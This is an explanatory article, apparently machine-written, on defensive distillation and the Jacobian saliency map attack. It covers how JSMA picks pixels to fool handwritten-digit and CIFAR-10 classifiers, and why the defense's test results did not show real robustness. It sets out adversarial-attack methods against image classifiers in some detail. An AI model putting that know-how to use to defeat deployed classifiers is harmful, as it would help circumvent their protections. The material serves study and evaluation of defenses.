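# Defensive distillation and the Jacobian saliency map attack: how a defense passed its test and was then broken

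## Class scores, temperature and adversarial examples

Defensive distillation is a way of training image classifiers, meant to protect them against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier puts them in the wrong class. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that it cut the success rate of one attack, the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), from 95.89% to 0.45% on a network that classifies handwritten digits. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner made three small changes to JSMA and reached 96.4% success on a network with the defense in place, as they reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. A month later, their paper *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* described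 three new attacks that found an adversarial example for every image tested, with or without the defense.

These numbers do not contradict one another, though they look as if they should. Seeing why takes some vocabulary, most of it simple.

### The classifier and its scores

A neural network that classifies images is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, its weights, which training sets from labeled examples. The input x is a list of pixel intensities. Most of the network's layers go into computing one raw score for each class, and these scores, the logits, can be any numbers at all, positive or negative. A last layer, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. If Z(x) stands for the logits and F(x) for the probabilities, then

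F(x) = softmax(Z(x)),

and the network assigns the image to the class with the highest probability.

The experiments on defensive distillation used two public collections of small images. MNIST has 70,000 handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is a grayscale picture of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with intensities scaled from 0 to 1. The pictures are nearly binary, since each pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink" (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*). CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color pictures, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, which makes 3,072 inputs. CIFAR-10 is much harder to classify. The undefended networks of Papernot and colleagues classified 99.51%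 of the MNIST test images correctly and 80.95% of the CIFAR-10 ones.

The softmax has one adjustable constant of its own, the temperature T, which divides every logit before anything else happens. For class i, with logit zᵢ,

F(x)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Ordinarily T is 1. Suppose that a network has only three classes, the digits 7, 1 and 3, and that for some image its logits are 10, 6 and 2. At T = 1 the three exponentials are about 22,026, 403 and 7.4, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities. At T = 100 the softmax works with 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02 instead, whose exponentials hardly differ.

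| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 0.982 | 0.347 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.018 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.320 |

Temperature by itself never changes the ranking of the classes, which is the same in both columns. It changes how unequal their probabilities are. The ratio of two classes' probabilities is exp(d/T), where d is the difference between their logits, so the 7 is about 55 times as probable as the 1 at T = 1 and 1.04 times as probable at T = 100. As T grows, the probabilities of all N classes approach 1/N, and as T shrinks toward 0, the leading class's probability approaches 1. Because only d/T matters, a network with logits of 1,000, 600 and 200 would give the same probabilities at T = 100 as the first network gives at T = 1. At T = 1, the second network's softmax would saturate, with one probability almost exactly 1 and the rest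 almost exactly 0.

Outside security, raising the temperature helps train a small network to imitate a large one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used it for this purpose. Much of what the large network has learned is in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. For example, it might give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another 2 the reverse, because the first looks more like a 3 and the second more like a 7. Probabilities this small have almost no effect on training unless a high temperature makes them larger.

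### Adversarial examples and the people who make them

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who also stated the problem in the form that later work kept. Given an image x and a label l other than the one the network gives it, the problem is to find the smallest change r such that the network classifies x + r as l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. For every network and image they studied, they found such a change that a person could hardly see.

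Oddly, the same networks tolerate far larger changes of other sorts. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, enough to make them hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. So a random change almost never points in a direction that causes misclassification, but a small change in such a direction is enough, and an attack is a method for finding one.

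A targeted attack has to make the network output a particular wrong class, which the attacker chooses beforehand. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong class will do. With ten classes, each image has nine possible targets, and the choice of target affects the results. Carlini and Wagner report figures for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. The work on defensive distillation is almost entirely about targeted attacks.

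*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), which introduced JSMA, ranks attackers by what they know. The strongest attacker has both the training data and the network with all its weights. The next has the network alone, followed by one with similar data but no network, one who can only submit images and read the outputs, and one who has only a collection of past inputs and outputs. JSMA assumes the attacker has the network and its weights. This amounts to full access here, because the attacker can run the network privately on any image and inspect every intermediate number. Carlini and Wagner defend the assumption as both conservative and realistic, because an attacker without access can train a substitute network by querying the original, attack the substitute, and use the results against the original.

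### Three ways to measure a change

"Slightly altered" needs a number attached to it, and the literature uses three. For an original image x and an altered image x′:

- The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, however much each one differs.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.
- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change.

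The L0, L2 and L∞ distances can disagree sharply. Turning 25 pixels of an MNIST digit from black to white gives an L0 distance of 25, an L2 distance of 5 and an L∞ distance of 1, the largest value possible. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 distance of 784, also the largest value possible, but an L2 distance of only 2.8 and an L∞ distance of 0.1. The first image is closer to its original under L0, but the second is closer under L2 and L∞.

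Goodfellow and colleagues base their argument for L∞ on the precision of cameras and file formats. A digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards anything smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a sensible classifier should ignore a change in which no pixel moves by more than that. They also explain how small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a class score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m, and the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.1 and n = 784, the rise is 78.4m, about as much as moving 78 pixels of average weight across their full range.

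A few-pixel attack works from the other end: it leaves most of the image alone and changes a handful of pixels by as much as it can. L∞ is useless for judging it, since one fully switched pixel already scores the maximum. L0 counts exactly what such an attack tries to keep small. Papernot and colleagues also had in mind inputs other than pictures, malware files for instance, where an attacker cannot nudge every feature a little and so has reason to touch as few as possible. (For color images the counting needs a convention. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three color values changes, whereas JSMA counts each color value separately, so that one recolored pixel can count as three.)

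Most attacks that look for a small change use gradient descent, which doesn't work directly on L0. Gradient descent computes how the distance and the network's output respond to a tiny adjustment of each pixel, makes the adjustments that help, and repeats. But L0 is a count of changed pixels. If a pixel has already moved by 0.20, moving it to 0.21 leaves the count the same, so the slope is zero. If it has not moved at all, even the smallest movement raises the count by one, so the slope is undefined. An attack meant to change few pixels therefore has to pick them by some other rule.

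### Gradients and the Jacobian

The usual rule relies on the slope of the network's outputs, which respond smoothly to changes in the pixels. The gradient of an output with respect to one pixel is the rate at which that output changes as the pixel's intensity changes and all the other pixels stay fixed. If the gradient of the probability of "7" with respect to some pixel is 0.02, brightening the pixel by 0.1 raises that probability by roughly 0.002. This figure is approximate because the gradient is the slope at the present image, and the slope can be quite different for a slightly different image.

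A toy network in the JSMA paper shows how much the gradient can differ from one point to another. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and one output, and its task is the logical AND: after rounding, the output should be 1 only if both inputs are 1. At (1, 0.37) the output is 0.11, which is right. At (1, 0.43) it is 0.95, which is wrong, since 0.43 rounds to 0. A change of 0.06 in the second input has produced an adversarial example, and the average slope over that step is 14. Close to (1, 0), though, the gradient is so small that someone who looked only at the slope there would not know the output rises steeply further along.

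A real classifier has many outputs and many inputs, and the Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For MNIST, with ten classes and 784 pixels, it has 7,840 entries, and the entry for class j and pixel i is ∂F(x)ⱼ/∂xᵢ. Papernot and colleagues call it the forward derivative to distinguish it from the gradients used in training, which measure how the training error responds to the weights rather than how the outputs respond to the image. The attacker computes the Jacobian by applying the chain rule layer by layer, which requires the weights, so the attack assumes access to them. JSMA uses the table to rank pixels by how much changing them would raise the output for the target class and lower the outputs for the others.

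One can draw up the same table for the logits Z instead of the probabilities F. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the ten entries for any one pixel in the F table must sum to 0, and a change that raises one class's probability must lower the combined probability of the others. The logits have no fixed sum, so changing a single pixel can raise all ten at once.

### What an attack can prove

Papernot and colleagues define a network's robustness as the average size of the smallest change that makes it misclassify an image, taken over the images it is likely to be given. A robust network's adversarial examples are therefore far from the original images on average. The robustness at a single image is the radius of the largest ball around it that contains no adversarial examples.

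Computing this radius exactly is impractical for a network of ordinary size. Szegedy and colleagues called the exact computation a hard problem and settled for an approximation, because the function a network computes is not convex, and a search that only moves downhill can stop at a local minimum instead of the lowest point. Trying every possible change is also impractical, since there are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose ten pixels out of 784, and the chosen pixels can then be changed in many ways.

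A successful attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. If an attack makes the network misclassify a digit by changing 30 pixels, the nearest adversarial example is at most 30 pixels away. It may be much nearer, and a better attack might find one at 12.

In the evaluation of defensive distillation, JSMA stopped without success once it had changed more than 112 pixels. Such a failure shows only that the attack found no adversarial example on the path it took, not that none exists within 112 pixels of the original. JSMA follows a single path, adding pixels and never reversing a choice. A lower bound would have to cover every image within that distance, and the attack tested very few of them. Establishing such a bound requires a proof. Carlini and Wagner describe that approach as sound but substantially harder in practice, and they say every attempt up to then had relied on approximations.

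A failed attack can be evidence of robustness if there is good reason to think it would have found any nearby adversarial example. Success on undefended networks is some reason to think so, but not enough, because the defense may have changed the information that guides the attack. In the toy network, an attack that started at (1, 0) and stopped wherever the slope was negligible would fail, even though there is an adversarial example 0.43 away. Carlini and Wagner observe that JSMA "makes no claims of optimality", so stopping it does not imply stopping other attacks. JSMA failed in 99.55% of attempts on the distilled MNIST network, but none of those failures established a minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example.

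## The Jacobian saliency map attack, November 2015

JSMA takes an image and a target class and turns pixels fully on, two at a time, until the network outputs the target. Finding the smallest change that does this is impractical, so Papernot and colleagues choose the pixels by a rule of thumb.

The rule adapts the saliency map, an older tool that rates each pixel by its influence on a class score. Researchers first used these maps to visualize what a classifier responds to. An adversarial saliency map rates each pixel by how much changing it would help an attacker make the classifier output a chosen class.

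### The loop

Besides the target class t, the attacker sets two constants. One is θ, the amount to add to each chosen pixel, and the other is Υ, the largest percentage of pixels that the attack may change. For MNIST, Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1, so every chosen pixel ends up at 1, fully white. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available and pick the pair with the highest score.
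3. Set both pixels to 1 and strike them off the list of available pixels.
4. Run the network on the new image. Stop if it outputs the target class, if the number of changed pixels has reached the limit, or if no pixels remain. Otherwise return to step 1.

Papernot and colleagues chose θ = +1 after seeing that smaller steps increased the number of changed pixels, which they wanted to keep low. However, smaller steps reduce the L2 distance. Wiyatno and Xu measured this trade-off on a variant of JSMA in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018). With full steps, the variant changed 14.9 MNIST pixels on average, at an L2 distance of 3.04. With steps of 0.1 and a cap of 0.5 on each pixel's total change, it changed 31.5 pixels on average, at an L2 distance of 1.71.

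### Scoring a pair of pixels

For a pixel i, let a(i) be the derivative of the target class's output with respect to that pixel, and let b(i) be the sum of the derivatives of the other nine outputs. An attacker who brightens pixels wants a(i) to be positive and b(i) to be negative. The simplest saliency map gives a pixel the score a(i) × |b(i)| if both signs are right, and 0 otherwise.

Papernot and colleagues found this too strict, since very few single pixels pass. They therefore score pairs, in which one pixel can make up for a small flaw in the other. For pixels p and q,

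α = a(p) + a(q)

β = b(p) + b(q)

so α estimates the pair's effect on the target class and β its summed effect on all the other classes. A pair qualifies only if α > 0 and β < 0, and its score is −αβ, which is then positive. Because the score is a product, a pair that raises the target's output a great deal but barely lowers the others can lose to one that does a fair amount of both.

(Readers who look the attack up in CleverHans, a software library of standard attack implementations, may miss the pairs. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, print the single-pixel formula and add only in a footnote that both the original attack and their own code select pixels in pairs.)

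Suppose three pixels, p, q and r, are available. The values below for p and q come from an example in the JSMA paper, and r is invented.

| Pixel | a: effect on the target | b: effect on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| p | 5 | 0.1 |
| q | −0.5 | −6 |
| r | 3 | 0.4 |

None of them qualifies alone. Brightening p or r would raise the other classes' outputs in total, and brightening q would lower the target's. In pairs they do better:

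| Pair | α | β | Score −αβ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 0.1 − 6 = −5.9 | 26.55 |
| q and r | −0.5 + 3 = 2.5 | −6 + 0.4 = −5.6 | 14.0 |
| p and r | 5 + 3 = 8 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 | none, since β > 0 |

The attack sets p and q to 1, computes a new Jacobian and starts again with the remaining pixels. It rejects the pair p and r, although that pair has by far the largest α, because its β is slightly above zero.

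If p and q both started at 0 and the outputs were linear, this step would raise the target's output by 4.5 and lower the other nine by a total of 5.9. That whole decrease might come from classes that were already far behind, while the output of the class that the attack has to overtake stays the same.

### Logits or probabilities

The numbers in this example must be derivatives of logits. If they were derivatives of probabilities, a(i) and b(i) would sum to zero for every pixel, but for p they sum to 5.1.

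In the JSMA paper's general description of the method, Papernot and colleagues define the saliency map on the class probabilities. In the validation section, however, they explain that their code differentiates the last hidden layer, whose ten outputs, one for each digit, are the logits. They say the softmax makes the derivatives extreme and the saliency map less accurate, and they report better results without it. The published success rate of 97% is therefore for the logit version.

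Carlini and Wagner named the logit version of the attack JSMA-Z and the softmax version JSMA-F. They distinguished the two because Papernot and colleagues had switched to the softmax output when they tested defensive distillation, and so had tested it with a slightly different attack from the one whose results they had published. Papernot and colleagues mention only the Jacobian of the network's output in their paper on the defense, but Carlini and Wagner confirmed the switch by writing to them. Both versions fail on distilled networks, JSMA-F because its gradients vanish and JSMA-Z because it gives weight to changes that hardly matter.

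The switch also changes how the attack selects pixels. With probabilities, b(i) = −a(i) for every pixel, so β = −α for every pair. The two conditions reduce to one, α > 0, and the score becomes α². The attack therefore picks the two pixels with the largest a(i), and no pixel can make up for a flaw in another the way q does for p in the example.

Both versions work on ordinary networks, and later measurements do not show a general advantage for logits. With a random target and no limit on the number of pixels, the logit version (JSMA-Z) changed an average of 56 pixels on Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network, and the softmax version (JSMA-F) changed 45. On CIFAR-10, JSMA-Z needed fewer changes than JSMA-F, 58 compared with 110. Wiyatno and Xu counted only the easiest target for each image, on networks distilled at T = 1, which offers no real protection. The softmax version needed 17.9 pixels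 on MNIST and 15.5 on CIFAR-10, while the logit version needed 52.0 and 42.2.

Papernot and colleagues introduced both versions, but the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) credits Carlini and Wagner with the softmax version, and Wiyatno and Xu credit them with the logit version. Wiyatno and Xu also use a plus sign for brightening pixels and a minus sign for darkening them, so "JSMA-F" in their tables means the softmax version that darkens pixels.

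### The test on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues trained a network modeled on LeNet, an early, much-studied design for reading handwritten digits. It classified 99.41% of the test images correctly. They first took one image of each digit and, with no limit on the number of changed pixels, tried to make the network classify it as each of the other nine. All 90 attempts succeeded. They also ran the attack on a black image, once for each target digit. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the pixels it switched on formed a recognizable digit, which suggests that the saliency map finds pixels relevant to the class.

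The main test used 30,000 images, 10,000 each from MNIST's training, validation and test data. Each image had nine target classes, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack reached the target class in 97.10% of them, and the rate was almost the same for all three groups. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. The average was 4.44% when failed attempts, which reached the limit on changed pixels, were included. Each attempt took less than a second on a machine with a graphics processor.

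Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, and 1 and 7 were hard targets to reach. Papernot and colleagues followed the class probabilities during the attack and found that the hard cases needed more changed pixels to leave the original class. Once an image had left it, the distance to the target class was about the same in all cases.

They also tried darkening pixels instead of brightening them, with θ = −1 and both sign conditions reversed. This succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, though the successful ones changed slightly fewer pixels (3.62%). They attribute the lower success rate to the information lost when pixels are darkened, which leaves the network less to base a confident wrong answer on.

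### Where the limit of 112 pixels came from

In the main test, Υ was 14.5%. The attack changed two pixels per step, so it could take at most 784 × 0.145 / 2 steps, which rounds down to 56. It could therefore change at most 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image.

Papernot and colleagues chose this value because raising it further hardly improved the success rate. Their second reason was a study with 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants judged whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. They identified 95.3% of the unaltered images correctly. They identified 90% of the altered images correctly when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, but only 71% when it had changed more.

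When Papernot and colleagues evaluated defensive distillation, they again stopped the attack at 112 pixels, citing this study and arguing that people would detect larger changes. The study doesn't establish this, because participants were asked to read the digits, and someone can read a 4 correctly while plainly seeing white specks around it. The limit marks only roughly where alterations begin to interfere with reading, since two averages, one for each side of 14.29%, don't show a sudden drop at the 113th pixel. The researchers also kept the limit of 112 for CIFAR-10, where it is 3.6% of the 3,072 inputs, although the participants had seen only handwritten digits.

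The exact limit made little difference on the undefended MNIST network, because most attacks succeeded long before reaching it. It matters more for a network that resists the attack for longer, since an adversarial example that required changing 114 pixels would count as a success for the defense.

### A greedy search and what it costs

Papernot and colleagues describe JSMA as a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". It picks the highest-scoring pair of pixels at each step and never reverses that choice, so it can miss a smaller set of pixels that would also change the classification. For example, changing ten pixels might be enough, but those ten might not include the pair that scored highest at the start.

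Wiyatno and Xu's variant, Maximal JSMA, can brighten or darken pixels at any step and counts any wrong class as success. An optimal search with this freedom would never need more pixels than an optimal search restricted to brightening. Maximal JSMA needed fewer pixels than brightening alone on MNIST (14.1 on average against 17.9) but more on CIFAR-10 (19.1 against 15.5), so its greedy choices missed shorter solutions at least on CIFAR-10.

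Another weakness is that the score uses slopes to predict the effect of moving a pixel as far as it will go. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested such predictions in a search that changes a few whole pixels of color images. On nine CIFAR-10 networks, most of the way through the search's first thousand steps, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On a network with standard training, it was slightly negative. The paper proposes using the gradient to choose a change, but keeping the change only if it brings the image closer to misclassification. When the attack kept every change instead, it failed on 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more images. These figures do not carry over directly to the MNIST networks and images of 2015, which were quite different, but JSMA also keeps every change, checking only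 whether the network now outputs the target class and not whether the last step helped.

Sparse-AutoAttack, the current standard for testing resistance to few-pixel attacks, combines two gradient-based attacks with a random search that doesn't use gradients. It counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds.

JSMA's search over pairs also takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million pairs of color values. Carlini and Wagner also attacked a network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. That network takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 inputs, and they estimated that each step of JSMA would take about 2³⁶ operations, or 69 billion. The success rate fell sharply when they dropped the search over pairs. They therefore recorded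 both versions of JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image, but only because the search required too much computation.

Only JSMA-Z needs to search over pairs of pixels. In JSMA-F the best pair is always the two pixels with the largest a(i), and a single pass through the 268,203 derivatives would find them. Carlini and Wagner had seen something similar on MNIST in July 2016, when their modified attack, which also used softmax probabilities, lost no accuracy by choosing one pixel at a time.

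## Defensive distillation and its evaluation, November 2015 to May 2016

Papernot and colleagues published defensive distillation in November 2015, the same month as JSMA, and tested it against that attack. They adapted the defense from a technique for making networks smaller. The paper appeared in May 2016 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference.

### Distillation as a way to shrink networks

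Averaging the predictions of several networks trained on the same data usually improves accuracy, but running such an ensemble for many users can take too much computation. Hinton and colleagues wanted a single small network that kept most of the accuracy of an ensemble or of one very large network. They trained the small network on the large model's probabilities, which they call soft targets. These carry information that ordinary labels lack, because they include probabilities for the wrong classes too.

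The large model computes its soft targets at a high temperature. The small network trains on them at the same temperature, then runs at T = 1 after training. When the correct labels were also available, Hinton and colleagues got better results by training the small network to match both the labels and the soft targets, usually with a much lower weight on the labels.

On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at T = 20. Hinton and colleagues also tried removing every 3 from the images used for distillation, so the distilled network could learn about 3s only from the large network's soft targets for images of other digits. It misclassified 133 of the 1,010 3s in the test set, and only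 14 after they raised one constant that had made it answer "3" too rarely.

Papernot and colleagues hoped to use the same effect for security. They reasoned that if soft targets help a network generalize beyond its training images, they might also help it correctly classify images that an attacker has slightly altered.

### The defensive procedure

The main change from ordinary distillation is that the second network has the same architecture as the first, since the aim is no longer to save computation. The procedure has four steps:

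1. Train a first network on the training images and their correct labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run this network on the same training images, still at temperature T, and record the probabilities it gives to all ten classes.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the same images at temperature T, with the recorded probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature of the second network, the distilled network, to 1 and deploy it.

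In step 3, a badly written 7 that resembles a 1 might be labeled 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", instead of its original 1 for "7" and 0 for everything else. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) explain in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that returning to T = 1 in step 4 makes the deployed network's predictions more confident.

Papernot and colleagues had decided in advance that a defense should leave the architecture almost unchanged, keep the network's accuracy and speed, and work against adversarial examples fairly close to the training images. Distillation easily meets the first requirement. It adds a second round of training, but the deployed network needs the same amount of computation per image as an undefended one.

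Their account of why soft labels should help starts from the training loss. For an image x with label y, the loss is

−Σᵢ yᵢ log F(x)ᵢ.

With a hard label, yᵢ is 0 for every class but the correct one, so the loss depends only on the correct class's probability. Raising that probability lowers the total of the other nine, because all ten must sum to 1, but a hard label doesn't specify how that total is divided. Papernot and colleagues call this a lack of precision and describe the other outputs as unconstrained, which is slightly too strong because their total is constrained. A soft label also specifies how the total is divided among the nine wrong classes.

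They also noticed that perfect training would make the second network reproduce the first, because the loss in step 3 is lowest when the two networks' probabilities are equal on every image. Hinton and colleagues had similarly shown that when the temperature is high compared with the logits, distillation amounts to matching the first network's logits, up to a constant added to all of them. Papernot and colleagues replied that real training never reaches this optimum, because the problem is not convex and the data are finite, and that the second network did resist attacks better in their experiments. This doesn't explain the improvement, because if the second network is safer only because it copies the first one imperfectly, there is no obvious reason why its errors should make it harder to attack.

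### The argument from the Jacobian

The theoretical case rests mainly on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives from which JSMA chooses pixels. Differentiating the softmax at temperature T gives, for class i and pixel j,

∂F(x)ᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) × F(x)ᵢ × Σₗ F(x)ₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ),

where the sum runs over all classes l. Papernot and colleagues conclude that a higher temperature makes every entry smaller in absolute value, because the expression contains the factor 1/T and because the softmax divides the logits by T before exponentiating them.

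They turn this into a proposition about attacks. Let r(δ) be the smallest distance an attacker must move from an image to change the output probabilities by δ, where δ is half the sum of the absolute changes. According to the proposition, r(δ) never decreases as T rises, and it goes to infinity as T does. In the limit, every class has probability 1/N for every image, so no perturbation changes the output.

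The limit is correct, but the entries do not always shrink as T rises. In the three-class network from the first section, the logits for the digits 7, 1 and 3 are 10, 6 and 2. If brightening some pixel raises the logit for 7 at a rate of 1 and leaves the other two unchanged, the derivative of the probability of 7 with respect to that pixel is 0.018 at T = 1, 0.048 at T = 5 and 0.002 at T = 100. It rises at first because at T = 1 the 7 already has almost all the probability and can gain little more.

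A more basic difficulty is that r(δ) measures changes in probability, while an attacker wants to change the class. Temperature does not affect the ranking of the classes, so if the weights stay the same, an image that fools the network at T = 1 also fools it at T = 100, and the nearest adversarial example is exactly as far away. A higher temperature makes the probabilities change less, but it also reduces the change needed to switch the class. In the three-class example, the 7 and the 1 become equally probable after the probabilities change by about 0.48 at T = 1, but by only 0.007 at T = 100.

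So a higher temperature can improve robustness only if it leads training to different weights. Papernot and colleagues claim that a network trained at high temperature learns to be insensitive to small changes in its input, and that its weights preserve this insensitivity when the temperature returns to 1. The formula alone gives no reason to expect small derivatives in the deployed network, because the factor 1/T is then 1 and the softmax no longer shrinks the logits. But the proof varies T for a given set of logits and does not examine how training affects them. The derivatives of the deployed networks did turn out to be tiny, but Carlini and Wagner later attributed this to logits that had grown with the training temperature.

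### The argument from stability

A second argument uses a theorem from learning theory. A learning method is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the resulting model's loss on any input, and this change shrinks toward zero as the training set grows. By the theorem, a stable method generalizes if its training loss also approaches the lowest possible value. A method generalizes, in this sense, if its model's expected loss on new data approaches the best achievable.

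Papernot and colleagues argue that high-temperature labels make distillation stable. If two training sets differ in one image, the first networks trained on them at a sufficiently high temperature give nearly the same probabilities to every image, so the second networks train on nearly the same labels. They say that distillation also minimizes the loss on its training data, so the theorem applies.

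Even if every step holds, the conclusion applies only to new images drawn from the same source as the training images. Adversarial examples do not come from that source, as Papernot and colleagues themselves point out, because an attacker builds them to defeat what the network has learned. The undefended MNIST network generalized well in the theorem's sense, with 99.51% accuracy on the test images, but JSMA still succeeded against it in almost every attempt.

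Papernot and his colleagues describe their theoretical analysis of defensive distillation as a first step toward connecting distillation, learning theory and robustness, not as a definitive argument. They concede that they have not strictly proved that a distilled network generalizes better than an ordinary one, and that no good learnability results for deep networks were known. The case for the defense therefore depended mostly on experiments.

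### The test against JSMA

For each dataset, Papernot and colleagues trained a nine-layer network without the defense and distilled networks at nine temperatures from 1 to 100. They ran all the distilled networks at temperature 1 during the attack. They picked 100 test images at random and used JSMA to try to make each network classify every image as each of the nine other classes, for 900 attempts per network. JSMA raised each input feature it selected by 1 on MNIST and by 2 on CIFAR-10, and an attempt counted as a failure if it needed to change more than 112 features.

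| Training temperature | JSMA success on CIFAR-10 (%) | JSMA success on MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89 | 95.89 |
| 1 | 92.78 | 91 |
| 2 | 87.67 | 82.23 |
| 5 | 67 | 24.67 |
| 10 | 47.56 | 6.78 |
| 20 | 18.23 | 1.34 |
| 30 | 13.23 | 1.44 |
| 40 | 9.34 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 6.23 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 5.11 | 0.45 |

The best MNIST result, 0.45%, corresponds to 4 successes in 900 attempts. Most of the drop on MNIST occurs between T = 2 and T = 10. From T = 20 on, the number of successes varies between 4 and 13, which is too few to rank the temperatures. On CIFAR-10, the success rate falls more slowly and is still falling at T = 100.

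(Other figures are in circulation. The paper's own text gives 89.9% for the undefended CIFAR-10 network and 16.76% for the one distilled at T = 20. Papernot and McDaniel later described the drop on MNIST as one from 97% to 0.45%, but the 97% comes from the first test of JSMA, on a different network.)

Papernot and colleagues attribute the leveling off to the fact that once the probabilities are all close to 1/N, a higher temperature cannot make them much more even. On CIFAR-10, the highest of the ten probabilities averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40. The lowest possible value is 0.10.

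Defensive distillation had little effect on accuracy. Across all temperatures, the MNIST networks lost less than 1.28 percentage points and the CIFAR-10 networks lost at most 1.37, while some CIFAR-10 networks improved. At T = 20, accuracy was 99.05% on MNIST and 81.39% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.51% and 80.95% without distillation.

The networks distilled at T = 1 serve as a rough control, because they were trained on a first network's probabilities but without a raised temperature. JSMA succeeded against them in 91% of attempts on MNIST and 92.78% on CIFAR-10, where its success rate was higher than against the undefended network. The control may be less informative on MNIST, because a confident network's labels at T = 1 are almost hard and add very little information. On CIFAR-10, the top class received an average probability of 0.72, which left 0.28 for the other classes. The results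 fit the view that the temperature stopped JSMA and that the knowledge in the soft labels contributed little.

### Gradients and confidence

Papernot and colleagues next checked whether distillation had reduced the network's sensitivity. For each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they computed the average absolute value of the gradients that an attacker would use. Distillation at T = 100 reduced the number of images with an average above 0.001 from 4,763 to 172, and increased the number with an average below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908. Numbers that small are near the limit of what the 32-bit arithmetic in their software can represent.

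They took this as evidence that the distilled network is a smoother function, meaning that its output changes little near an image, and inferred that an attacker would have to make larger changes. They say in the abstract that the reduction in gradients, by a factor of 10³⁰, can explain the fall in JSMA's success rate. It can, because JSMA ranks pixels by these gradients and cannot rank them usefully when the gradients are practically zero. But they would have measured the same reduction if distillation had removed the gradients only at the original images and left the adversarial examples where they were.

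Elsewhere in the paper, Papernot and colleagues reject double backpropagation, which trains a network to have small derivatives, partly on the grounds that it constrains the network only very near the training examples. A gradient measured at a test image is open to the same objection, because it describes the response to an infinitesimal change, while an attacker makes finite changes.

They also measured confidence on the CIFAR-10 test images. Each image's score was the probability the network gave its predicted class if the prediction was right, and 0 if it was wrong. The average score was 71.85% for the network distilled at T = 1 and 81.06% for the one distilled at T = 20. The second network classified 81.39% of the images correctly, so its average confidence on those images must have been about 99.6%.

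Papernot and colleagues report the higher confidence as a further effect of distillation and do not connect it with the small gradients. A network this confident has outputs close to 1 and 0 around most images, so its gradients there are small. But it still has to distinguish ten classes, so between an image of a cat and an image of a dog, the probability of "cat" has to fall from almost 1 to almost 0. If it does not start falling near the cat image, it must fall more steeply further along. Small gradients at the images are therefore weak evidence of how far away the boundary is.

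### The 790% gain in robustness

Papernot and colleagues based their most direct claim that adversarial examples had moved further away on the last experiment. They could not compute robustness as they had defined it, so they approximated it with JSMA. For each of the 10,000 test images, they took the smallest number of inputs that JSMA had changed across all nine target classes, then averaged these numbers.

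On MNIST this average rose by 790%, from 1.55% of the pixels (about 12) for the undefended network to 13.79% (about 108) for the network distilled at T = 20. The paper's summary of results gives 14.08% instead of 13.79%, and the abstract rounds the increase to 800%. On CIFAR-10 the average rose by 556%, from 0.39% of the inputs to 2.56% at T = 50.

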